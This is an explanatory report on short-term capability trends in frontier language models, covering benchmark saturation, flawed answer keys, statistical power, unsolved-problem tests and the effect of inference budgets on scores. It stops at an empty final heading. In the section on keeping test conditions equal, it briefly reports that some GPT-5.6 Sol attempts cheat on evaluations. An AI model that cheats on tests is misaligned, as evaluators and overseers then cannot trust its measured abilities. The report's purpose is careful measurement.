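# Short-term capability trends in frontier language models and whether they show a ceiling

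## What is being measured, and four meanings of a ceiling

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of a text is. It can write a letter, a computer program or a mathematical proof by adding likely pieces one after another. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and their makers release new ones every few months. After each release, people argue about whether the new model is better than the last or the gains are flattening. They disagree most about research-style problems, such as a difficult piece of mathematics or a machine-learning experiment, which take an expert hours or more and have no solution to look up. The question is hard to settle within a few months, partly because people mean several different things by a plateau.

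### How a model gets better

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted in a process called training.

In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to give the actual next tokens a higher probability. Developers track this phase with log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token in text not used in training. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter scores 1.39, so lower is better. Bigger models, more text and more computation all lower the score. Predicting tokens teaches the model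 more than grammar, because a model that can follow a proof will predict the next line of the proof better than one that cannot.

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The method suits verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, such as code with tests or problems with numerical answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the variant behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares them under fixed rules, so nobody has to supply worked solutions. Answers that beat the group's average become more likely. If every answer fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that question, so developers need tasks that the model can already solve some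 of the time. This kind of training produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

Performance also depends on inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, usually counted in tokens or dollars. A model can use more of it by thinking for longer or trying again. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of ten, the attempts are independent, and a checker recognises a correct answer. With no change to the weights, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds 88% of the time, and for forty attempts the figure is 98.5%. The second twenty attempts use as much compute as the first twenty but add only about ten percentage points. Much research has no such checker, and without one the gain mostly disappears.

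An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, sometimes for hours. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses its next step. In a test, the software around the model, called the harness, sets the tools, the memory, the number of attempts and the rule for stopping. Agents have improved fast. Stanford HAI reported that their accuracy on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance, though agents still failed about one attempt in three on structured tests.

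### The frontier, and who can use it

A frontier model is one whose scores match or come close to the best of any model at the time. This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can only test the models they can use. A model is public if anyone can use it and internal if only its developer can. Some models are in between, available only to approved organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos class shows how far the public record can lag behind capability. The company first judged the model too dangerous for general use and gave it to a handful of organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that a public version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, followed less than three months later. A chart of public models therefore shows the jump in June, although the capability existed in the spring. This error is trivial on a chart covering several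 years, but it can take up half of a six-month chart.

The split persists in a milder form. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Tests of Fable in mathematics or ordinary programming should therefore measure Mythos's abilities nearly as well. Outsiders can't make a similar inference about internal models, for which they have only the developer's word. Public models may appear to stop improving because a developer is holding something back, or improve suddenly because it has released advances it had been holding back.

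In November 2026, the three big American developers each released a new flagship model within ten days of each other. The dates and list prices below come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own pages.

| Model | Developer | Release | Dollars per million tokens, in / out | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 8 / 40 | public |
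| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 8 / 40 | approved organisations |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | 4 / 20 from December | public |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | 8 / 40 | public |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 17 November | 2 / 10 | public |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | 3 / 15 | public |

In early December, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the best claim to the top of the public list. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Whether Astra or Fable leads depends on the settings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a late-November review for his newsletter thezvi, noted that Fable leads the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis at "max" effort, and that the leaders tie at 62 one setting lower. Astra and Fable are level on the Epoch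 Capabilities Index, the main public attempt to combine each model's results on many tests into a single score.

Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model that many programmers still prefer for daily work, is a little behind Fable. Anthropic reports that it scored 62.3% on the programming test FrontierSWE v2, against Fable's 69.9%. Google's Gemini 4 line, which began with Argon in October, also belongs in the group, since the same Anthropic table shows Carbon scoring 53.9% on AutomationBench, against Fable's 51.4%.

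### Four claims that go by the name of a plateau

A ceiling is a level that more effort of the same kind does not raise. The word means little unless people specify what is limited, and in arguments about language models they use it to make at least four different claims.

People sometimes use "ceiling" to mean that a test is saturated, with the best models all scoring so high that it no longer separates them. The plateau in scores then reflects a limit of the test rather than of the models. Stanford HAI found that tests meant to stay hard for years were saturating within months, and that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions meant to be hard for AI. A test can also saturate under one harness but not another. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to its developer's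 tools and 70.3% with the standard one.

A different claim is that a training method yields less than it used to. To test this, one would hold the method fixed, multiply its computation by some factor, and see whether the improvement is smaller than it was the last time computation grew by that factor. This claim can be true while models keep getting better. A developer might find pretraining disappointing and still release a much stronger model because of gains from reinforcement learning. Past claims of a plateau have often been about one method, but people took them as claims about the whole field.

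A ceiling could also mean that each further gain costs more. If ten times the computation always adds the same number of points, the method has not weakened by the check just described, but each step costs ten times as much as the one before. More money could always raise the level, but progress would stop once nobody would pay for the next step. Test results from a single date show this pattern. With the adapted harness on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Sol reached 98.2% for about $1,500 and Astra reached 100% for about $4,100, so gaining the last 1.8 points made the total cost 2.7 times as high. Some of that increase is inevitable near the top of any test that ends at 100%. The cost of using a strong model can fall over time, as it did when Anthropic cut its token prices by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. But list prices don't measure the cost of training, which is where rising costs would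 first become a problem.

The remaining claim, that users notice no difference, depends on who the users are and what they ask for. Someone whose questions an older model already answered well won't notice an improvement. A new model can also be cleverer but less pleasant to work with. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers of Astra complained of unproductive loops and work that stopped too soon, despite the model's impressive test results. Every, a company whose 30-person team tries new models on its own work, said that nobody there who tried Astra 6.2 switched back to it. Yet one user, in the reactions thezvi collected, said the model had finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Opus 5.5. These volunteered anecdotes are weak evidence of how common each reaction is, but they show that the same release can seem worse to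 writers and much better to people with hard problems.

The Arena leaderboard shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. People compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the votes produce ratings like those in chess. Stanford HAI found the top four companies within 25 points of one another in March 2026. By the standard formula for such ratings, a 25-point lead means winning about 54 votes in 100, which few users would notice. The companies' ratings converged while all of them were rising, so the narrow gap is not evidence of a plateau. The best rating rose from 1,322 in early 2023 to 1,503, a difference that means winning about 74 votes in 100.

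Usage is a less subjective measure, though an imperfect one. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, a December study of the company's business customers, found that weekly requests to its frontier models per active user grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, while all requests grew 1.4-fold. Better answers may have led customers to choose the stronger models more often, but so may new products and changed prices, and OpenAI sells the models it was studying. Across 19 departments, usage growth had a correlation of 0.34 with the models' gains on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, so differences in those gains account for about 12% of the differences in usage growth. With so few departments, a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about one time in six or seven. These data show at best a weak link between better scores and changes that users act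 on.

An invented example shows that the four claims are independent. A test has 100 mathematics problems, but four have wrong answer keys, so a model that answers every problem correctly scores 96. Model A scores 95 in January, and its successor, B, scores 96 in June. On a fresh set of 50 harder problems, A's predecessor solved 8, A solves 20 and B solves 32. Each step used the same training method, the same added computation and the same amount of money. Mathematicians who switch from A to B finish work they could not finish with A. Only the first test is at a ceiling. If an office that drafts routine letters tries both models, its staff cannot tell them apart. For that office, "users notice no difference" is also true, although neither the training method nor the cost of progress has changed.

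### Why months are harder to judge than years

The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, and 44 in the year to that date. Most of them are smaller or cheaper versions that were not going to set a record. OpenAI accounts for 14 of the 44, but its best public model changed only three times between June and November, with GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Releases also cluster because companies respond to one another, so the three flagship releases within ten days in mid-November reveal very little about the rate of improvement leading up to them.

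Scores are noisy, and measuring over a shorter window does not reduce the noise. A model that gets 60% on a test of 50 problems has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. If the frontier gains two points a month on that test, it gains six points in three months, well inside the margin, and 48 in two years. When a straight line is fitted to evenly spaced releases, halving the window makes the estimated slope nearly three times as uncertain, because there are fewer releases and they are closer together in time.

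Test scores can also be wrong for reasons other than chance. Stanford HAI reported that the share of invalid questions on nine common tests ranged from 2% to 42%, that some models do worse in independent testing than their developers claimed, and that many widely used tests don't report statistical significance. Developers also prompt their models in non-standard ways, which makes comparisons between models unreliable.

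The model under test may also change while its name stays the same, so two scores recorded two weeks apart can come from different software. According to Keverenge, OpenAI responded to poor early reviews of GPT-6.2 by saying that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. One mathematics user found Astra "basically unusable at first" but good after an update.

Tests also change, because their makers replace them as they saturate and fix them when errors are found. Eight of the nine tests in OpenAI's main launch charts for GPT-6.2 have version numbers. Stanford HAI gave a score of 66.3% for OSWorld, and Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 a score of 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1. Some unknown part of that 23-point difference may come from the change of version.

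Researchers get around this in two main ways. A capability index, such as Epoch's, estimates one score per model from many tests, so the series can continue after any single test stops being useful. A time horizon replaces percentage scores with the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double, and a ceiling on this measure would appear as doubling times that keep increasing.

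## Choosing research problems that can show a gain within months

Capability indices and time horizons are both calculated from results on individual problems, so they cannot show a gain that those problems do not measure. To show a gain within a few months, a problem set must include some problems that the best current model solves and many that it fails. If the model fails them all, a better one may too, and if it solves nearly all of them, there is little room for improvement. The answers must not be in the training data, because a model may repeat a solution that it could not have found itself. The grading must be correct. There must also be enough problems to distinguish a real difference from luck, and their difficulty should vary widely so that the set remains useful after the next release or two.

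In practice, these aims conflict. Publishing the problems lets outsiders find marking errors but also puts the problems into future training data. Research-style problems take experts a long time to write, so the hardest sets tend to be small. Unsolved problems have no answers to leak, but nobody knows how hard they are, and some may be impossible.

### Why the best score on a fixed test flattens

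Suppose ability and difficulty lie on one scale, and a model of ability *a* solves a problem of difficulty *d* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*d* − *a*)). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 95% when it is three units higher.

Suppose all the problems on a test are equally hard, and ability rises by exactly one unit with each release. If the first model scores 5%, the next seven score about 13%, 28%, 51%, 74%, 89%, 96% and 98%. The gain per release grows from about 8 points to 23 and then shrinks to about 3, even though ability rises at a constant rate. On a chart, these scores form an S. The curve flattens at the top because scores can't exceed 100%, and faster progress would make it flatten sooner, so the flattening is not evidence that the models have stopped improving. Similarly, the steep middle can be mistaken for an acceleration in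 ability.

Converting each score *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) straightens the S-curve, because in this simple model the result equals ability minus difficulty. Near the top, though, the conversion magnifies the effect of luck. On a test of 41 problems, going from 20 correct answers to 21 adds 0.1 units of estimated ability, while going from 39 to 40 adds 0.7. A perfect score converts to infinite ability, which only means that the test is too easy to measure the model's ability.

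Mixing easy and hard problems stretches the S-curve of scores over a longer period but makes comparisons at any one time less precise. The best model will almost certainly solve the easiest problems and fail the hardest, so only the ones in between help to distinguish it from its successor.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to saturation

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, maintains FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program marks the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the hardest tier began with 50 problems, two of which were public, and scores count only the other 48.

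The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro then solved six problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including four that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The next record was 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the problem set with a corrected one, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September. QbitAI reported that Astra later solved the last problem no model had solved,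 and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | original | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | corrected | about 75% | about 31 of 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | corrected | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

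Only the last three rows are comparable with one another, so a single trend line through all six scores would be misleading. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones in the tier, leaving 43, of which 41 count towards scores. Across all of FrontierMath, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems (42%). As many as 19 of the 48 problems originally scored in Tier 4 therefore had something wrong with them. At worst, a model that answered every question correctly would have scored 60% on the original set, and its successors would have scored no higher. An unknown part of the rise from 38% to 75% comes from the corrections and removals.

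Epoch found the errors late, with help from models. In January 2026 it discovered that its marking program had rejected correct answers to one Tier 4 problem from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and that another problem was misstated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and that the human review that followed raised the share.

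Bad answer keys surface only when models get good, because a weak model's disagreements with the key are mostly the model's own mistakes. If 30% of a key's answers are wrong and models never make the same mistakes as the key, a model that can solve 20% of the problems is right in about 7% of its disagreements with the key, while a model that can solve 90% is right in about 73%. When a strong model's answers are marked wrong, the key is therefore worth checking.

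A faulty test can easily be mistaken for a limit on models, as an earlier estimate shows. In October 2025, Epoch pooled many runs by several models on FrontierMath's easier tiers and found that at least one run had solved 57% of the problems. More attempts added little. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Epoch stated its conclusion in the title, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Eight months later, Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected versions of those tiers.

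The estimate was about the models of 2025, and newer training could be expected to beat it. But the later corrections suggest that flawed problems explain part of the limit. Epoch left 172 of the 300 problems in those tiers unchanged, which is also 57%. The match may be a coincidence, since a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a flawed problem, but many of the problems that looked out of reach may have been impossible to get marked right.

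### Leaked answers and unfair checks

Leaked answers can raise scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the withheld problems, though Epoch AI did not consider the difference statistically significant. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were also from the withheld group. Both checks are small, but neither shows any sign of a leak.

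SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, had both kinds of error. The model must fix a reported bug, and automatic tests check the fix. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of a plateau caused by the test itself. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

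That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the set. Because OpenAI chose tasks with many failures, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362. Still, a programmer who made no mistakes could have scored only about 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training. A model that remembers the accepted repair can pass even an unfair test, so a score above about 84% may reflect memory more than programming skill.

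### How many problems are enough

The same model would score somewhat differently on another set of equally hard problems. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a score *p* on *n* problems, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a score of 50%, that is 7.6 points on 43 problems and 7.8 points on the 41 that Epoch scores.

The difference between two models' scores is noisier than either score alone because chance affects both. If each model takes its own set of 43 problems and both score near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √2 times 7.6, or 10.8 points. The difference must then be about 21 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the usual 95% level. Even a true gap of that size would reach significance only about half the time. Detecting a true gap of 10 points four times out of five would take about 390 problems per model, more than the 338 in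 the corrected FrontierMath.

Both models can attempt the same problems, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. Problems that both solve or both fail don't help determine which model is better, so one can look only at the rest. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solves any remaining problem.

If an old model solves 20 of 41 problems and a new one solves 27, the gain of 17 points is not statistically significant when the results are treated as scores on separate sets. But if the new model solved eight problems that the old one failed, and the old one solved only one that the new one failed, the gain is significant, because a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance only 4% of the time. With a split of twelve to five, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven 14% of the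 time. Whether the gain is significant therefore depends on the two models solving mostly the same problems, which readers can check only if the tester publishes the results for each problem.

On a 41-problem set, the smallest gain that can pass this test is 15 points, where the newer model solves six problems the older one failed and fails none the older one solved. No single step on the corrected Tier 4 is that large. Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by about five problems, and Astra leads Fable 5 by four. The combined gain from GPT-5.5 to Astra is significant. Astra failed only one problem, so GPT-5.5 can have beaten it on at most one. The least favourable split is therefore ten to one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time if the two models were equally good. Someone who compared each model only with the one before it could have reported "no significant improvement" twice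 while the models improved a good deal.

A model's results also vary from one run to the next. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs under different test conditions, but only four were the same, so Epoch AI counted eight different problems in all. When a newer model solves a problem that an older one missed, the difference may therefore come from this variation rather than from progress. Averaging each model's results on every problem over several runs reduces the noise, but each added run increases the cost.

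### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues tried to measure how often tests lose the ability to separate the best models. They collected 60 text-based tests, mostly ones used often in developers' reports or the research literature. For each test, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio *R*, and defined a saturation index as e^(−*R*²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error, meaning the test can't reliably separate the top five models, and close to 0 when the gap is relatively large.

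By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). The share was 43% among tests less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant, but when the researchers considered all the features together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 tests were private, so the study had little chance of detecting one.

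The count of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to use the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, which they did to stop very large tests from dominating the results. If the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%, their method treats the test as having 20 questions. This gives an index of 0.84, which counts as high, whereas using all 400 questions would give 0.03, which counts as low.

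Using the full number instead barely changed the ranking of the tests, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The study is therefore better evidence for how the tests rank by saturation than for how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't distinguish tests that are too easy from tests that are too hard. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and use the word "stagnation" for models that bunch together far below the maximum. The distinction matters for the newest mathematics tests. On a test of 68 previously unsolved problems, one model scored 3% and the other four scored zero. Those scores give an index of 0.78, so the test counts as highly saturated even though 97% of it remained unsolved.

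### Problems that nobody has solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which vary widely in difficulty and importance. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked those he considered the most interesting and difficult of the 652 still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns his selection into a test of 68 conjectures. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It works alone, without internet access, and has one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

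A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A model that fails all 68 could still have a true success rate of up to about 5%, so the test can't rank those four or detect any progress between them, even though GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored 13 points apart on the corrected Tier 4.

Astra solving two conjectures while each of the other models solved neither is weak evidence even for Astra's lead, because two coin tosses land the same way half the time. Repeated attempts provide much stronger evidence. Counting the original run and further attempts with some changes to the agent's set-up, Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and the other in all four, and every solution cost less than $300.

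Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports attempts with larger budgets, in which Astra solved three more conjectures at least once. Astra tried most of the remaining 63 two to five times each without solving them. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

A fixed list of problems that records every failure gives a success rate, which news of individual breakthroughs can't provide. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so outsiders can't work out how often they succeed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, produced with Claude in November 2026, but even a result this prominent doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

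Lean makes the marking much more reliable, but it also tests whether a model can translate its proofs into Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to formalize a deep result that Lean's library lacked. The test probably understates mathematical ability, because a model that finds a proof but runs out of money while translating it scores zero.

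A Lean check also covers only what is written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* described a study that found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution did not correspond to the argument in the paper. The Erdős test avoids part of this problem because the checker accepts only proofs of the exact conjecture Epoch supplied, but people still have to check that the Lean statement means what Erdős meant. Bloom reviewed the 18 statements an AI system had translated for the test.

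The number of unsolved problems on the list is also falling quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) recorded that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. This count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so it can't be compared with Astra's two. Every model Epoch had tested by that date had a training cutoff before the first solution. For later models, Epoch plans to drop the problems solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

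That rule is fair, but it removes the problems that proved easiest. It would also remove both of Astra's official successes, reducing Astra's score to zero. If a later model solved a few of the remaining problems, progress would seem to have started from zero, and the size of the gain over Astra would be hard to judge.

Epoch has a second collection of unsolved problems, in which each answer is an object that a custom program can check, such as a matrix with certain properties. It had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. The update log for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* shows that such a list is hard to keep stable. Epoch dropped two problems because the programs might have missed correct solutions, another because it no longer expected a solution small enough to check, and one about hypergraphs because it later decided the problem was not notable enough.

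Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that the hypergraph problem was the first in the collection that AI had solved. The problem was later dropped, perhaps for good reasons, but removing problems after a model has solved them makes progress look slower than it was. It is safer to settle the list in advance and publish results with and without any problem that later seems unsuitable.

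The First Proof project uses problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but not published, so each problem has a solution and a known difficulty. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model correctly answered six or seven of the ten questions in the second batch. A score at that level is useful for detecting further gains because it can still move in either direction. But with ten problems, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, and the marking requires experts. Thirty referees assessed 39 submissions, and experts must repeat much of that work for every new model.

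### What new tests cost

Some people who build tests argue that it is becoming too expensive to show what the best models can't do. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000 to make, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) counts it as saturated. Tests of long tasks need more expert time, because someone has to measure how long the tasks take people. If two specialists each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, they need 3,200 hours in total. At a little over $300 an hour, that costs a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

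These figures are a good argument against the old kind of test, which Epoch describes as text-only tasks that are easy to mark, that experts can finish in several hours, and that people do better than models. Epoch proposes dropping at least one of these conditions. Tests that use unsolved problems drop the last one, since they need no human result for comparison. In the Erdős test, volunteers and Google DeepMind had already written 50 of the 68 conjectures in Lean, and the official run of Astra cost about a fiftieth of that million dollars. The money is spent on running the models instead, and it has to be spent again for each release.

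Proving that models can't do something is harder than detecting a gain. Ruling out a dangerous ability requires problems that the best model reliably fails, and good reason to think that the failures aren't due to the budget or the test. Detecting a gain over several months only requires that the newer model solve more of the same sound problems than the older one. A test can show this while scores are still in the middle of its range, even if it will be useless a year later.

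Time may be a tighter limit than money. Tier 4 went from launch to saturation in about 14 months. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that FrontierMath's makers expected saturation within a year or two. At the time, GPT-5.4 Pro held the record on the easier tiers with 50%. Fable 5 reached 87% on the corrected version in June 2026. A replacement has to be ready while the old set still separates models, so that several models can be tested on both to link the two series of scores.

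## Keeping test conditions equal between old and new models

A good set of problems shows progress only if the old and new models attempt it under the same conditions. A score depends on the model's tools, its budget and the marking rules, so a difference in any of these can change the apparent gap between the models. That gap exaggerates progress if the newer model had easier conditions and hides it if the older one did. Identical conditions can also hide progress if they are too restrictive for the newer model to show what it can do.

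### What has to stay the same

The budget limits how long a model can work on a problem. Raising it for the newer model exaggerates progress, because the older model might have solved some of the problems it failed if given more time. Even an equal budget can give the newer model more time if it is set in dollars. Anthropic cut the price by a fifth between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, so the same money buys 25% more tokens. A comparison at equal cost fairly shows what customers get for their money, but it may overstate the gain in ability.

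Tools have a similar effect. A model that can run code can check thousands of cases that another model would have to work through in writing, and a model with internet access may find the answer online. Giving the newer model extra attempts also favours it if only one has to be correct. So does telling it when an answer is wrong, which prompts it to keep looking.

Many models have a reasoning setting, which controls roughly how much they write before they answer. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a coding agent fixed a bug in an astronomy program in 47% of runs at low effort and 99% at high or maximum effort. Testing an old model at low effort and a new one at high effort could therefore show a 52-point gain on this task even if the model had not improved. The result also depended on the instructions. The agent had only the original bug report in the runs with the 47% success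 rate, but it succeeded 99.6% of the time across ten more structured descriptions of the same bug.

Marking the newer model more leniently than the older one exaggerates its gain, while stricter marking hides it. Correcting an answer key between the two tests usually makes progress look faster, as it probably did on FrontierMath, unless someone re-marks the older model's answers with the new key. Markers also need a consistent rule for attempts that cheat, because the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how such attempts are counted.

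### How larger budgets change the scores

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured the effects of budget, attempts and feedback. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. They gave five tests to six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same harness and a high reasoning setting. When a run became too long for a model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

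Each model attempted every problem in ten independent runs. In five runs, the harness reported whether each answer was correct and stopped the run after a correct one. In the other five, it reported only that it had saved the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if a second model judged that the first kept repeating itself. A problem counted as solved if any of the submitted answers was correct.

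The table compares testers' usual budgets with the larger ones in this study. Where the usual budget is a range, the table gives the top of the range. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in budget.

| Test | Problems used | Usual budget, tokens | Extended budget, tokens | Mean gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
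| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench, hard set (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores gained 1.3 points from a budget increase of only about a third. They were rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. So were all ten models in a set of 71 hacking exercises capped at 50 million tokens per run. The hacking results came from earlier work by the institute, and together with another cybersecurity test they bring the study to 12 models and seven tests.

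HealthBench is the clearest case of a flat curve. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing. Even here, the limit applies only to making a single run longer. When McFadyen and colleagues split the full budget among ten runs and counted the best result, the share of conversations that reached a middling mark rose from 50% to 78%. They suggest that the curve may be flat because the models lack the medical knowledge, the marking does not register better answers, or the harness does not suit the test.

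On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the four newer models generally kept improving as the budget grew. A low budget limit would therefore reduce the newer models' scores more than the older models', which can make progress between model generations appear to plateau.

Suppose an older model can solve 38 of 100 problems within a million tokens, and a newer model can solve 40. That looks like a plateau. But with ten million tokens, the older model can solve 42 and the newer one 70. If testers keep the smaller limit for years, they may continue to report small gains while the models learn to solve much longer problems.

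The study's breakdown of the gains suggests this is a real risk. Newer models solved more of the FrontierMath problems, and more consistently, but the number of tokens they needed per solved problem did not fall significantly. A fixed token limit would matter less if newer models reached the same answers with far fewer tokens. The FrontierMath evidence is thin, though, because a gain of 11.7 points on 12 problems is less than one and a half problems, and the newer models may have seen some of the problems in training.

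On some tests, the rules on attempts affected scores more than the budget did. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers added 9 points when it received no feedback and 25 when it was told which answers were wrong. On FrontierMath, the gains were about 5 and 8 points. The scores without feedback are generous, because a correct answer counted even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most tests.

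Splitting a fixed budget into more attempts can make progress look slower. On all five tests, older models tended to benefit more from the split than newer ones. Replacing one long run with ten short ones raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath it lowered the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing old and new models over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve. This costs more than measuring a single score, but it lets readers tell whether a model has stopped improving or the test ended too early.

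### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

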